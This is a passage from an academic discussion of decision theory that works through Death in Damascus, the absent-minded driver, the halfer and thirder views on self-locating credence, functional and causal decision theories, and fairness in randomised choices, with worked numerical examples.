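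Solomon observes that this assumes indifference to risk. In the theory he borrows from Lara Buchak, a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring its probability. Suppose her credence is ½ that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and ¼ for each box. A box then offers a ¾ chance of at least $50 and a ¼ chance of $100, so it is worth 50 × (¾)² + 50 × (¼)² = $31.25 to her, and she takes the envelope. Causal decision theorists who think such caution is irrational can instead use it to explain away the intuition that the envelope is the right choice.

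Caution does not make the safe choice stable, however. Solomon accepts that an agent who is sure enough that the predictor expected the envelope will still want a box. The same is true of the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who squares his probabilities and thinks a box is 50 per cent likely to be full values buying it at 3 × (½)² − 1 = −$0.25, so he declines. But suppose the seller's wrong predictions are spread evenly over the options he does not choose. Once he is certain that he will decline, he thinks each box is 87.5 per cent likely to be full. Buying one is then worth about $1.30 to him, so he wants to buy.

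### What a predictable loss proves

A long-standing objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, responds with a game in which evidential decision theorists end up poorer. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has foreseen her strategy, but not the coin's result, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed.

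| | The demon guesses right | The demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, "Down" | 44 | 0 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, an evidential decision theorist compares how she would fare if the demon had foreseen each announcement. If he had foreseen "Down", he would have learned that the coin landed tails, and she would get 44. If he had foreseen "Up", he would have learned nothing about the coin, and she would get an average of 34. So she says "Down". Across heads and tails, she averages 42. An agent who follows Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "Up" either way, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and the agent averages 127.

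Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists cannot consistently appeal to average returns, not that their theory is false. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the theory's followers would do better on average, but the size of that prize has no bearing on what to say after tails, which is the only point where the two theories disagree.

His argument does not answer the objection from the Adversarial Offer. Nobody in his game ends up with less money than she started with, but the buyer in the Adversarial Offer pays a stranger when he could have walked away. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a voluntary loss because any theory will do worse than some rival in a game designed to reward that rival. A voluntary loss also gives people a motive to set up the game.

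Evidential decision theorists also face the related complaint about choices that do worse whatever the boxes contain. Gallow's contestant gives up $60 of Oliver's money to avoid hearing what he can see, then takes box L. If she had listened and taken M, he would have been $70 better off, whichever prediction the producers had made. Wells used a sequential game of this kind against evidential decision theory, and Gallow points out that the same argument applies to an agent who pays for the order of the boxes in Utility Cycle. A causal decision theorist who excuses her $60 as the price of choosing one step at a time must therefore give up Wells's argument against evidential decision theory.

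## Learning where one is: the absent-minded driver

In the cases so far, a predictor makes the agent's act evidence about where Death is or what a box contains. A plan can also start to seem wrong halfway through without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a driver who cannot remember how far along his route he is.

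In Zollman's version, a philosophy professor driving home must pass two identical barns and turn just after the second. Getting home is worth 3 to her. If she turns after the first barn, she gets hopelessly lost, which is worth 0. If she never turns, she also gets lost but discovers her mistake sooner, which is worth 1. She tends to daydream, so when she sees a barn she cannot tell whether she has already passed one. She knows all this before she leaves her office.

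### The best plan

Since the professor cannot tell the barns apart, she cannot plan to do different things at each. Always turning is worth 0 and never turning is worth 1. But suppose she has a device that she operates afresh at each barn, and that tells her to turn with probability q. If she follows it, she turns at the first barn with probability q, gets home with probability (1 − q)q and passes both barns with probability (1 − q)². The plan is worth

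V(q) = 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q − 2q²,

which is greatest at q = ¼, where it equals 9/8.

So randomising beats both pure plans, which it could never do for the traveller in Death in Damascus. The gain comes from using the device twice. If the professor tossed a coin once at her office and then did the same thing at both barns, she could never get home, and her plan would be worth an average of 0 and 1. If she uses the device separately at each barn, she may continue at the first and turn at the second, which would get her home. Piccione and Rubinstein show that, in problems of this kind, randomising can be strictly better only if the agent may face the same choice twice on one journey and can't tell the occasions apart.

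### The temptation at a barn

The professor sets the device to ¼, drives off and sees a barn. She always reaches the first barn and reaches the second three times in four, so she would see an average of 7/4 barns per trip, one of them the first barn. It seems reasonable for her to have a credence of 1 ÷ 7/4 = 4/7 that this is the first and 3/7 that it is the second. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states the general rule, which is to divide the probability of reaching a place by the expected number of visits to all the places that look the same.

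Suppose she now holds that credence fixed and asks which setting would be best from here on. If this is the first barn, a setting of q is worth V(q), as it was at the office. If it is the second, q is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Her expectation is therefore

W(q) = 4/7 × (1 + q − 2q²) + 3/7 × (1 + 2q) = 1 + (10q − 8q²)/7.

This is greatest at q = 5/8, where it equals 81/56. Keeping to ¼ is worth only 72/56, so it looks as if she should turn with a much higher probability than she planned.

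Piccione and Rubinstein found a similar temptation in their own version, where the payoffs are 0, 4 and 1. They thought it paradoxical because, when the time comes to carry out the plan, the driver's tastes have not changed and he has learned nothing he did not expect.

However, the professor cannot simply adopt the new setting as her policy. If she turned with probability 5/8 at every barn, she would reach the second less often, and her credence that she was at the first should be 8/11. Repeating the calculation with that credence gives a best setting of 7/16, then 17/32, and the answers converge on ½. Only ½ is the best setting given the credence it implies, a condition Piccione and Rubinstein call time consistency. But V(½) = 1, so she would do no better with this setting than by never turning.

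### Controlling only the present turn

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any inconsistency, arguing that a driver at one intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". The figure of 5/8 was calculated as if the professor controlled both turns. But if she is at the second barn, the first is behind her, and if she is at the first, she will have forgotten her decision by the time she reaches the second.

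She should therefore hold fixed that she turns with probability ¼ at the other barn, and ask only what to do at this one. Turning is worth

4/7 × 0 + 3/7 × 3 = 9/7.

If she continues at the first barn, she can expect ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 3/2 from following the device at the second. Continuing is therefore worth

4/7 × 3/2 + 3/7 × 1 = 9/7.

Following the device is worth 9/7 as well, because it selects between two acts that are each worth that much. The temptation has gone.

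If c is the probability that she turns at any barn she reaches, turning now is worth 3(1 − c)/(2 − c) and continuing is worth (2 + c)/(2 − c). These are equal only when c = ¼. If she is sure that she always continues, turning is worth 3/2 and continuing is worth 1. If she is sure that she always turns, she knows that she is at the first barn, where turning is worth 0 and continuing is worth 3. So neither pure option is ratifiable, but the plan she made at the office, to turn with probability ¼, is ratifiable.

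In their original article, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this kind of test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) identifies the test with causal decision theory, on the ground that departing from the plan at one point does not cause the agent to depart from it at another.

In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later. The question is fair, but a causal decision theorist can answer it. She can agree that turning now is strong evidence that she would turn at the other barn, but she leaves that evidence out of her calculation, as she does in Newcomb's problem.

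They have a better objection to Itzhak Gilboa, who models the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may act first. The two agents could coordinate so that one always exits and the other always continues. In the version with payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, this would yield 2 on average, but a single driver who cannot tell the intersections apart could not do this.

The temptation returns if the professor can control both turns. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who follows a computer program and can replace it at an intersection with another that then runs automatically. Suppose that the professor's device offers to change its setting to 5/8 for the rest of the trip, and makes no further offer once she accepts. If she is sure that she always declines, her credence that she is at the first barn is 4/7, and changing the setting is worth 81/56, against 72/56 for leaving it. But if she is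 sure that she always accepts, she can infer from an offer that she is at the first barn. Changing the setting there is worth only V(5/8) = 27/32, while leaving it is worth 27/16, because she would still change it at the second barn if she got that far. So neither answer is ratifiable. Aumann and colleagues' argument does not apply to this professor, because her decision at the first barn affects what happens at the second.

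### Two values for one plan

Zollman reaches a different conclusion about the ordinary case. He calculates that turning is worth 9/7 to the professor when she sees a barn, compares this with the 9/8 that her plan was worth at the office, and infers that to carry out the plan she must at some point choose an act she regards as irrational. But the two figures rest on different credences, and the credences that make turning worth 9/7 also make the plan worth 9/7.

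| Outcome of the plan | Value | Probability at the office | Credence at a barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at the first barn | 0 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| Gets home | 3 | 3/16 | 3/14 |
| Passes both barns | 1 | 9/16 | 9/14 |

The worst outcome seems less likely to her at a barn because she may already have avoided it. The worst trips end at the first barn, so they include only one sighting of a barn, while every other trip includes two. Although the worst trips make up a quarter of all trips, they therefore make up only a seventh of all sightings.

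A second article by Aumann, Hart and Perry, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), shows the same shift in an agent who makes no decisions about the route. The car leaves the road at the first intersection half the time. Otherwise, it reaches a second, where it is equally likely to go to B or C. The passenger cannot tell the intersections apart, and at each one he may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car ends up at C. Before the trip, one ticket is worth $25, less than its price. On the road, his credence that he is at the second intersection is ⅓, so his credence that he will reach C is ⅔ × ¼ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅓, and the ticket is worth $33.33.

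If he buys at every opportunity, he ends up with one ticket when the car leaves early and two when it goes on to B or C. His average gain is

½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × ($200 − $60) = $5.

So buying is a good policy even by the standards he had before the trip. A single ticket was a bad purchase at the start, but once on the road he buys more tickets during exactly those trips when they are more likely to pay out.

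The change in value still violates Arntzenius's principle of desire reflection. At the office, the professor values her plan at 9/8, although she is certain she will value it at 9/7 when she sees a barn. Piccione and Rubinstein report an odd consequence that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out. The driver may think an offer to buy him out of the trip is fair before he sets off, yet he would refuse it at the first exit.

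This can affect what the professor should do. Suppose that at every barn someone offers her 1.2 to give up the trip. The best plan she can make at the office is to accept, since the trip is worth only 9/8 to her there. But if she is sure that she will refuse and follow the device, the trip is worth 9/7 to her at a barn, so she has no reason to accept, and refusing is ratifiable. Accepting is also ratifiable, because if she is sure that she will accept, she knows that she is at the first barn and that driving on would only bring her to the same offer at the second.

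Permissive causal decision theory allows her to accept, as she planned. The best-equilibrium version requires her to refuse, because refusing is worth more given that she refuses. On Aumann and colleagues' analysis, therefore, the best plan remains rational, but so do some worse plans.

### Halfers and thirders

All of this depends on the professor's credence of 4/7 that she is at the first barn. This is a self-locating credence, meaning a credence about where or when one is, and philosophers disagree about how to form them. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is put to sleep, and a fair coin toss determines whether she wakes once (heads) or twice (tails). If she wakes a second time, she won't remember the first. "Thirders" say that her credence in heads when she wakes should be ⅓, and "halfers" say that it should still be ½.

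The figure of 4/7 is the thirder's answer. A halfer would keep the credence she had at the office, ¼, that she turns at the first barn. She would divide the other ¾ equally between being at the first barn and about to continue, and being at the second barn. Her credence that she is at the first barn is then ¼ + ⅜ = ⅝.

If she also follows causal decision theory, the plan is no longer stable. Turning is worth ⅜ × 3 = 9/8, while continuing is worth ⅝ × 3/2 + ⅜ × 1 = 21/16, so she would rather continue. But if she becomes sure that she always continues, she would rather turn. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz finds that when only getting home has any value, a causal halfer always prefers some pure option to the randomised choice she has made. The same is true with Zollman's payoffs.

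The halfer's problem resembles that of Plommer's contestant. Given that she is at the first barn, her credence that the device will show "turn" is ¼ ÷ ⅝ = ⅖, although she set the probability of that result to ¼. The result is therefore correlated with where she is, and following it is worth less to her than the average of turning and continuing, weighted by the probabilities she set. It is worth only 9/8, the same as at the office.

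An evidential decision theorist's credence about her position, and her expectations about the other barn, vary with the setting she is considering. For a thirder, a setting of q is then worth 2V(q)/(2 − q), which is greatest when q is about 0.42. For a halfer, it is worth V(q), as it was at the office. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, derives the corresponding formulas for payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, and argues that the paradox arises only for thirders.

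| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Turn with probability ¼ | No stable setting |
| Evidential decision theory | Turn with probability 0.42 | Turn with probability ¼ |

A causal decision theorist should accept Aumann and colleagues' account of what the professor controls, but she can use it to defend the plan only if she is a thirder. Betting arguments give her another reason to be a thirder. *Imperfect-Recall Games* cites Piccione and Rubinstein, Briggs (2010) and later work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on which combinations of credences and decision theory protect an agent from a Dutch book.

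Piccione and Rubinstein's example uses a fair coin that sends a driver down a road with either one intersection or two. At each intersection, someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the short road and loses $1 if he is on the long one. A halfer, whose credence that he is on the short road is ½, accepts if he considers only the present bet, because he values it at 5 cents. But he loses twice on the long road, so his average result is ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $2 = −$0.45. A thirder declines, because his credence that he is on the short road is ⅓.

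*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that when a game's total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each waking, a thirder who follows causal decision theory does as well as possible by the standards she had at the start, while a causal halfer may not. The result does not cover the professor's trip, because the value of what she does at one barn depends on what she does at the other. This is why even a causal thirder could be led to refuse the offer of 1.2.

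These results give the professor a practical reason to be a thirder, but they are not evidence about which barn she has reached. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says that the answer depends on whether rational norms tie a person's present beliefs to her earlier ones. If they do, halfing is the most plausible view, and if they do not, thirding follows. Someone who thinks that the traveller should calculate afresh from her present evidence may find thirding natural, but causal decision theory does not require it, because the theory specifies how to use credences about one's position but not how to form them.

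### Seeing a barn and seeing the result

Like the traveller who has seen heads, the professor has gained self-information partway through a randomised plan. But while the traveller learns what she is about to do, the professor learns from seeing a barn only that she is at one of two places, not whether she will turn. The professor could also be certain at the office that she would see a barn, whereas the traveller could not foresee heads.

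The professor gains both kinds of information if she operates the device at a barn and gets the result "turn". If she is a thirder, she regards this result as independent of which barn she is at, so her credence that she is at the first stays at 4/7, and turning and continuing are still worth 9/7 each. Like the traveller whose choice Death foresees, she has no reason either to follow the result or to abandon it.

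If she is a halfer and updates in the ordinary way, the instruction to turn raises her credence that she is at the first barn from ⅝ to 8/11. Turning is then worth 9/11 and continuing 15/11, so she should disobey. She has learned something about her position from the result, much as the traveller learns something from heads about a Death who can foresee coins.

Schwarz raises a difficulty with the thirder's tie in his 2008 draft. If the professor knows that she will be indifferent at every barn, it is unclear how she can be certain that she will turn with probability ¼. She needs a habit of following the device, just as the traveller needs a habit of following the coin. If she breaks every tie by driving on, her trip is worth 1 instead of 9/8, even though there is no predictor to exploit the habit. And if she knows that she has this habit, the tie disappears, because she now thinks it more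 likely that she has already passed the first barn, which makes turning look better.

Piccione and Rubinstein also object that a driver may have no randomising device. The professor's best plan is then never to turn, but if she is sure she will keep to it, she would rather turn when she sees a barn. Aumann and colleagues' analysis does not remove this temptation. Turning is not stable either, so she may remain undecided until something other than a reason makes her turn or drive on. She does as well as she would with the device if that process works independently at each barn and makes her turn one time in four, but she never gets home if it always has the same result at both barns.

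## How other decision rules behave once the result is known

The traveller's coin has landed heads, which selects Aleppo, but she can still stay in Damascus. If Death has foreseen where she will end up, a causal decision theorist who is sure of ending up in one city would rather be in the other. Evidential decision theorists avoid this problem, but they have trouble keeping to other plans.

### Evidential decision theory

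An evidential decision theorist scores each city by how good the news would be that she had gone there. If Death foresees destinations perfectly, both cities score 0. Neither score depends on how confident she is that she will obey the coin, so becoming sure that she will go to Aleppo does not make Damascus look better. She therefore has no reason to switch once she sees the result, but she has no reason to obey the coin either. If taking the camel to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 0.1, she stays in Damascus whatever the coin shows, and she would have planned to do so before the toss.

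If Death can predict coin tosses with 80 per cent accuracy, but not what people do afterwards, she switches, just as a causal decision theorist does. This is because heads is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, whatever she does next.

The two theories disagree about a Death who cannot foresee the coin but can recognise some of the people who will ignore it. Suppose the camel fare is 0.1 and some travellers save it by staying in Damascus however the coin falls. Death waits in Damascus for those he recognises, and is equally likely to be in either city for everyone else. The traveller thinks that if she stays after seeing heads, there is a 30 per cent chance that he has recognised her. The evidential formula then gives a value of 0.7 × ½ = 0.35 for staying and ½ − 0.1 = 0.4 for going, so she has a positive reason to follow the coin, and she does.

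A causal decision theorist has no stable answer here. If she is sure she will go, staying is worth 0.5 and going is worth 0.4. If she is sure she will stay, her credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.65, so staying is worth 0.35 and going is worth 0.55. Her deliberation settles only when her credence that she will go is ⅔.

The evidential decision theorist's difficulty arises when she learns about the state of the world rather than about her own act. Gallow's contestant gives up $60 of Oliver's money to avoid hearing what the boxes contain. She would prefer to listen and then take L anyway, but she could not carry out that plan, because whatever she heard would lead her to take M. Gallow says she violates "deontic reflection" because she chooses an option that she knows a better informed later self would wish she had not chosen.

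Gallow points out that defenders of either theory may add that a rational agent sticks to a good plan. An evidential contestant who could stick to such a plan would listen to Oliver, take L and save him the $60.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes a problem in which an evidential decision theorist changes her mind without having paid to avoid anything. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay.

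Before any letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist would plan to refuse, but when it arrives she pays, because refusing would be evidence that she has termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent. With a policy of refusing, her expected loss is $10,000. With a policy of paying, she also loses $1,000 in the 99 per cent of cases where her house is sound, so her expected loss is $10,990.

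### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators adding the same two numbers. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines one correctly giving a different answer would imagine the other giving that answer too. If Death predicts the traveller by working through an accurate model of how she decides, his prediction and her act are related in the same way.

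The formula differs from the causal one in what the agent supposes when she considers an act. Let f be her decision function and let do(f = A) stand for the supposition that its output is A, with everything that depends on that output adjusted to match. Then

F(A) = Σ P(K | do(f = A)) × v(A, K).

Soares and Levinstein summarise the change as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The homeowner's case shows how this differs from evidential decision theory. She refuses to pay, even though refusing is evidence that she has termites, because whether she has them does not depend on how she makes decisions.

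Soares and Levinstein describe their theory as a generalisation of Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every possible observation (here, heads and tails), and judges it by its expected value before she observes anything. Suppose again that the camel costs 0.1, but that Death now has a perfect model of the traveller and the coin is the only thing he cannot foresee. Following the coin gives her an even chance of living and makes her pay for the camel half the time, so that policy is worth 0.45. Staying in Damascus whatever happens is worth 0, because Death will be there.

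A causal decision theorist who had been sure she would follow the coin calculates, after seeing heads, that staying is worth 0.5 and going 0.4. A functional decision theorist goes, because if she stayed on heads to save the fare, and stayed on tails too, Death's model of her would have done the same. She needs to settle in advance how she will read the coin, since following it and doing the opposite are both worth 0.45 as policies. Against the Death who foresees coins, however, her best policy is to do the opposite of what the coin selects.

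Functional decision theory is attractive because its followers do not need the driver with the closed carriage. *Functional Decision Theory* describes them as simply adopting the best disposition when they need it. Soares and Levinstein point out that the theory's followers also buy the merchant's coin in "Dicing with Death".

Yudkowsky supports the distinction between a predictor and a mere symptom by asking what a causal decision theorist would commit to in advance. She would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if she could do so before the prediction, but she would not commit to giving up smoking if smoking were harmless and an arterial lesion caused both cancer and a love of smoking. So even she seems to admit that the two correlations differ. But she can explain the difference in causal terms, since only the first commitment would cause anything good. The argument supports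 committing early, but it doesn't settle what she should do if she hasn't committed.

Causal decision theorists object that a functional decision theorist ignores what she can still affect. The objection is clearest in another of Soares and Levinstein's problems, in which the traveller can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb costs $1,001, but if she dies there she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501. Death has predicted her destination perfectly. If she goes to a city, she dies and gets nothing. If she climbs, she dies but comes out $500 ahead, so a functional decision theorist climbs.

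As she packs, she is certain that Death is already on the mountain. If she went to Aleppo instead, she would live, which is worth $1,000 to her, twice what she will get from the climb. Wherever Death is, she does better in either city than on Olympus. She replies that if her way of deciding had led to Aleppo, Death would have been waiting there. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still object that it describes a different history. In the actual one, Death is on the mountain, and she is giving up her life to match a prediction she cannot change.

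This is the disagreement over Newcomb's problem again, and the Olympus case is unlikely to settle it. Functional decision theory is also incomplete, as Soares and Levinstein acknowledge. It needs an account of what would be true if a function had a different output from its actual one, and of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together, and no full account exists. The traveller needs one to apply the theory. If Death reads her intentions from a tremor in her hand, his prediction is more like the smoker's lesion than like a second calculator, and the theory may give her no reason to follow the coin. The same uncertainty affects Egan's button case, where Soares and Levinstein prefer to treat being a psychopath as depending on how a person decides, but allow for other models.

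### Gallow's revised causal theory

In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow finds the predictability of a causal decision theorist's changes of mind most disturbing. The traveller could work out before choosing Aleppo that the choice would be evidence that Death is there. Gallow thinks she should take that into account in advance, without going back to judging acts by how good it would be overall to learn that she had done them.

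His solution is to separate two kinds of news. An act may be evidence of how good things already are, which the agent should ignore. It may also be evidence of how much good she is doing by performing it instead of an alternative, which she should count. For two options A and B, let

I_A = U_A(A) − U_A(B) and I_B = U_B(B) − U_B(A).

I_A is how much better A looks than B to an agent who is certain she will choose A, and I_B is how much better B looks than A to an agent who is certain she will choose B. She should prefer A if I_A is higher and B if I_B is higher.

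In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, Death guesses Damascus too often, so he is right 90 per cent of the time about people who go to Damascus but only 60 per cent of the time about people who go to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10. A traveller certain she will go to Aleppo values Aleppo at 4 and Damascus at 6, a shortfall of 2. If she is certain she will go to Damascus, she values Damascus at 1 and Aleppo at 9, a shortfall of 8. Both choices look mistaken once made, but Aleppo looks less mistaken, so on Gallow's theory she should go there, whatever her credence about her own act. By the ordinary causal formula, her deliberation would settle at a credence of ⅘ in going to Aleppo.

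Gallow lets an agent choose an unratifiable option, even over a ratifiable one, if its shortfall is smaller than the alternative's. This removes one motive for randomising, namely that no pure option is ratifiable. In Skyrms's shell game, Harper needed a randomised choice to keep the agent from choosing shell 1 and getting ten cents. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who follows Gallow's formula chooses shell 2 without randomising and gets $10.

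The formula preserves another motive, the motive to toss a coin, and even strengthens it. Suppose Death can foresee a toss but not how the coin will land. A traveller certain that she will toss sees no advantage in either city, so her shortfall is 0. If she is certain that she will go to Aleppo, she values going there at 0 and the coin at ½, measured as fractions of the value of her life, so she strictly prefers the coin. If the coin costs a fee f, the shortfalls are f for the coin and ½ − f for the city, so she buys the coin for any fee below ¼. An evidential or functional decision theorist would pay up to ½.

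Gallow accepts this kind of verdict in a problem from Spencer and Wells. A predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent will not point to. Her predictions are perfect if the agent points with the left hand and no better than chance if the agent points with the right, but using the right hand costs a small sum. Gallow recommends paying to use the right hand. Pointing to the same box with the left hand would have earned slightly more wherever the money is, so he has to give up the principle that an agent should never choose an option when some other option would do better in every possible state. He defends this by arguing that, for every option in this problem, the agent has reason to prefer some alternative. A causal decision theorist who takes M in Newcomb's problem because it always holds ten dollars more than L may be unwilling to give up that principle.

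Once the coin has landed, a traveller who follows this theory does not waver, because each option's score already includes what she would learn by choosing it. She switches against the Death who foresees coins. She follows the coin against the Death who recognises some of the people who save the fare, because going has a shortfall of 0.1 and staying has one of 0.2. But being steady within a single choice does not make her steady across a series of them, and she still pays the $60 in Utility Cycle.

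### Wanting the coin for its own sake

Some agents have trouble acting on the result of a coin toss even when there is no predictor. Zollman describes an academic choosing between two flight itineraries, one with a short connection and one with a long one. The short connection is worth 1 to her if her first flight is on time and 0 if it is late. She can say only that the probability of a late first flight is between 20 and 70 per cent. She judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that range, a rule called Γ-maximin.

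Suppose the long connection is worth 0.8 to her if the first flight is late but only 0.2 if it is on time, because she then has to wait at the airport and regrets her caution.

| | 20% chance of delay | 70% chance of delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short connection | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long connection | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The coin is strictly better than either itinerary, because each itinerary does well where the other does badly. (A coin that selects the short connection with probability 3/8 would be better still, worth 0.5 whatever the chance of delay.) She asks a friend to toss a fair coin and book the flight, and the friend tells her that it landed heads, which selects the short connection. Her worst case drops from 0.46 to 0.30, although she has learned nothing about the weather or the airline. She now wishes that she had booked the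 long connection, and would like it even more if her friend tossed again. She would also have wanted another toss if the coin had selected the long connection.

If the flyer's friend tells her the result and lets her change the booking but refuses to toss again, she ends up with the long connection whichever way the coin lands, and her worst case is 0.32. Before the toss, she would therefore give up as much as 0.14 to keep her friend from telling her. Zollman finds the same pattern in a man who is unsure how to weigh his career against his family. If he judges each itinerary by the weighting that gives it the lowest value, both are worth 0 to him and tossing a coin between them is worth 0.5.

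Buchak's theory of risk, which Solomon applied to cautious agents, permits a preference for the coin even when all the probabilities are precise. It weights each improvement on an option's worst outcome by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. An agent for whom r(p) = √p enjoys risk, since she treats a 25 per cent chance as if it were 50 per cent. Zollman gives her a choice between two gambles on an event with a probability of 0.1. Gamble A₁ loses 10 if the event happens and otherwise wins 2, while A₂ wins 10 if it happens and otherwise loses 2. Their values to her are

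A₁: −10 + √0.9 × 12 ≈ 1.38 and A₂: −2 + √0.1 × 12 ≈ 1.79.

For Buchak's gambler, selecting A₁ with a probability of about 0.517 and A₂ otherwise is worth about 2.42, because the mixture has more ways to turn out well and she overweights the small chance of the best one. If the device selects A₁, she values it at 1.38. She would then prefer A₂, and would prefer using the device again to either option. Zollman notes that there is no simple link between wanting to randomise and attitude to risk. The flyer wants a coin because she looks at the worst case, while Buchak's gambler wants one because she likes risk.

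### The parent and the second toss

A parent can attend his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, but not both. He thinks neither child has a better claim, so he tosses a coin, and he strictly prefers doing so to picking one himself. This preference violates expected utility theory, whose independence axiom implies that someone indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent between either of them and a lottery over the two. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, trace the example to the economists Peter Diamond and Mark Machina and prove that even very weak concerns for fair chances conflict with the axiom.

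The daughter wins the coin toss. Her brother argues that the parent should toss again, because the parent was unwilling to give the afternoon to one child outright and is now about to do that. The same argument would work after every later toss.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the parent by arguing that a risk already borne can still matter. The son had an even chance and lost. A parent who cares about fair chances may take that into account when he decides what to do next, rather than treating the decision as a new problem.

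Suppose the father values a procedure at 4p(1 − p), where p is his daughter's chance of having him at her game. The value is 1 when the chances are even and 0 when either child is certain to be chosen. If the coin selects the daughter and he considers only what can still happen, going to her game is worth 0 and tossing again is worth 1. But if he evaluates the whole procedure, including the possibility that the coin selected his son, carrying out the result keeps the daughter's chance at ½, for a value of 1. Tossing again only when the coin selects her would cut her chance to ¼, for a value of 0.75, so he goes to the softball game.

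Peter Wakker groups Machina's approach with McClennen's resolute choice, but Machina also explains why the earlier risk is still a reason. His explanation is most convincing for the parent, because the son's lost chance is part of how his father treated him. It can also be applied to the flyer, whose procedure as a whole is worth 0.46 if she keeps the short connection and 0.32 if she would always change to the long one. But it is hard to see why a flight that the coin could have selected, but didn't, should comfort her while she worries about a 70 per cent chance of delay.

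Many people do not reason as Machina's parent does. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020), in which one of 20 lottery tickets would win a prize. One recipient already held all ten red tickets, and subjects divided ten blue tickets between that recipient and another. The most common pattern was to give all the blue tickets to the person who had none, so that each had an even chance, but to divide them equally after learning that a blue ticket had won. This pattern gives the holder of the red tickets a 75 per cent chance overall.

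If these subjects wanted even chances overall and foresaw that they would switch, they should have been eager to prevent it. Roughly 40 per cent strictly preferred to commit themselves and roughly 30 per cent to stay flexible, but those who tended to switch disproportionately favoured flexibility. Many also left instructions in advance to share the blue tickets equally if one of them won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to stick to a simple rule of treating people equally at whatever point one has to choose. People who follow this rule would grant the son his second toss. This counts against treating Machina's answer as what fairness plainly requires, though it does not show that he is wrong about what the parent may rationally do.

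The parent could also treat an afternoon won in a fair draw as a different outcome from one given as a favour. He can then maximise expected utility and has no reason to toss again, since the daughter has already won a fair draw. Zollman considers this move for a traveller who enjoys tossing coins, and observes that the coin then gives access to new outcomes rather than mixing the original ones.

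### A lost mixture and a piece of evidence

The flyer, the gambler and the parent all prefer a mixture to any option it could select. Once they know the result, they no longer have the mixture, though they could restore it by tossing any fair coin. The result gives them no information about delays, the event they are betting on or what the children deserve.

A causal decision theorist never prefers tossing the coin to going to the better of the two cities. When heads gives her a reason to change her plan, it does so because heads, or her readiness to act on it, is evidence about where Death is.

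Machina's defence therefore does not help the traveller. Against the Death who foresees coins, tossing the coin and following it is worth only 0.2, even counting the branch that did not occur, so an agent who counts the risks she has already borne would still go to the other city. Unlike the flyer, who wants to stay ignorant, the traveller would give up as much as 0.3 to see the coin, because seeing it raises her chance of living from ½ to 0.8.
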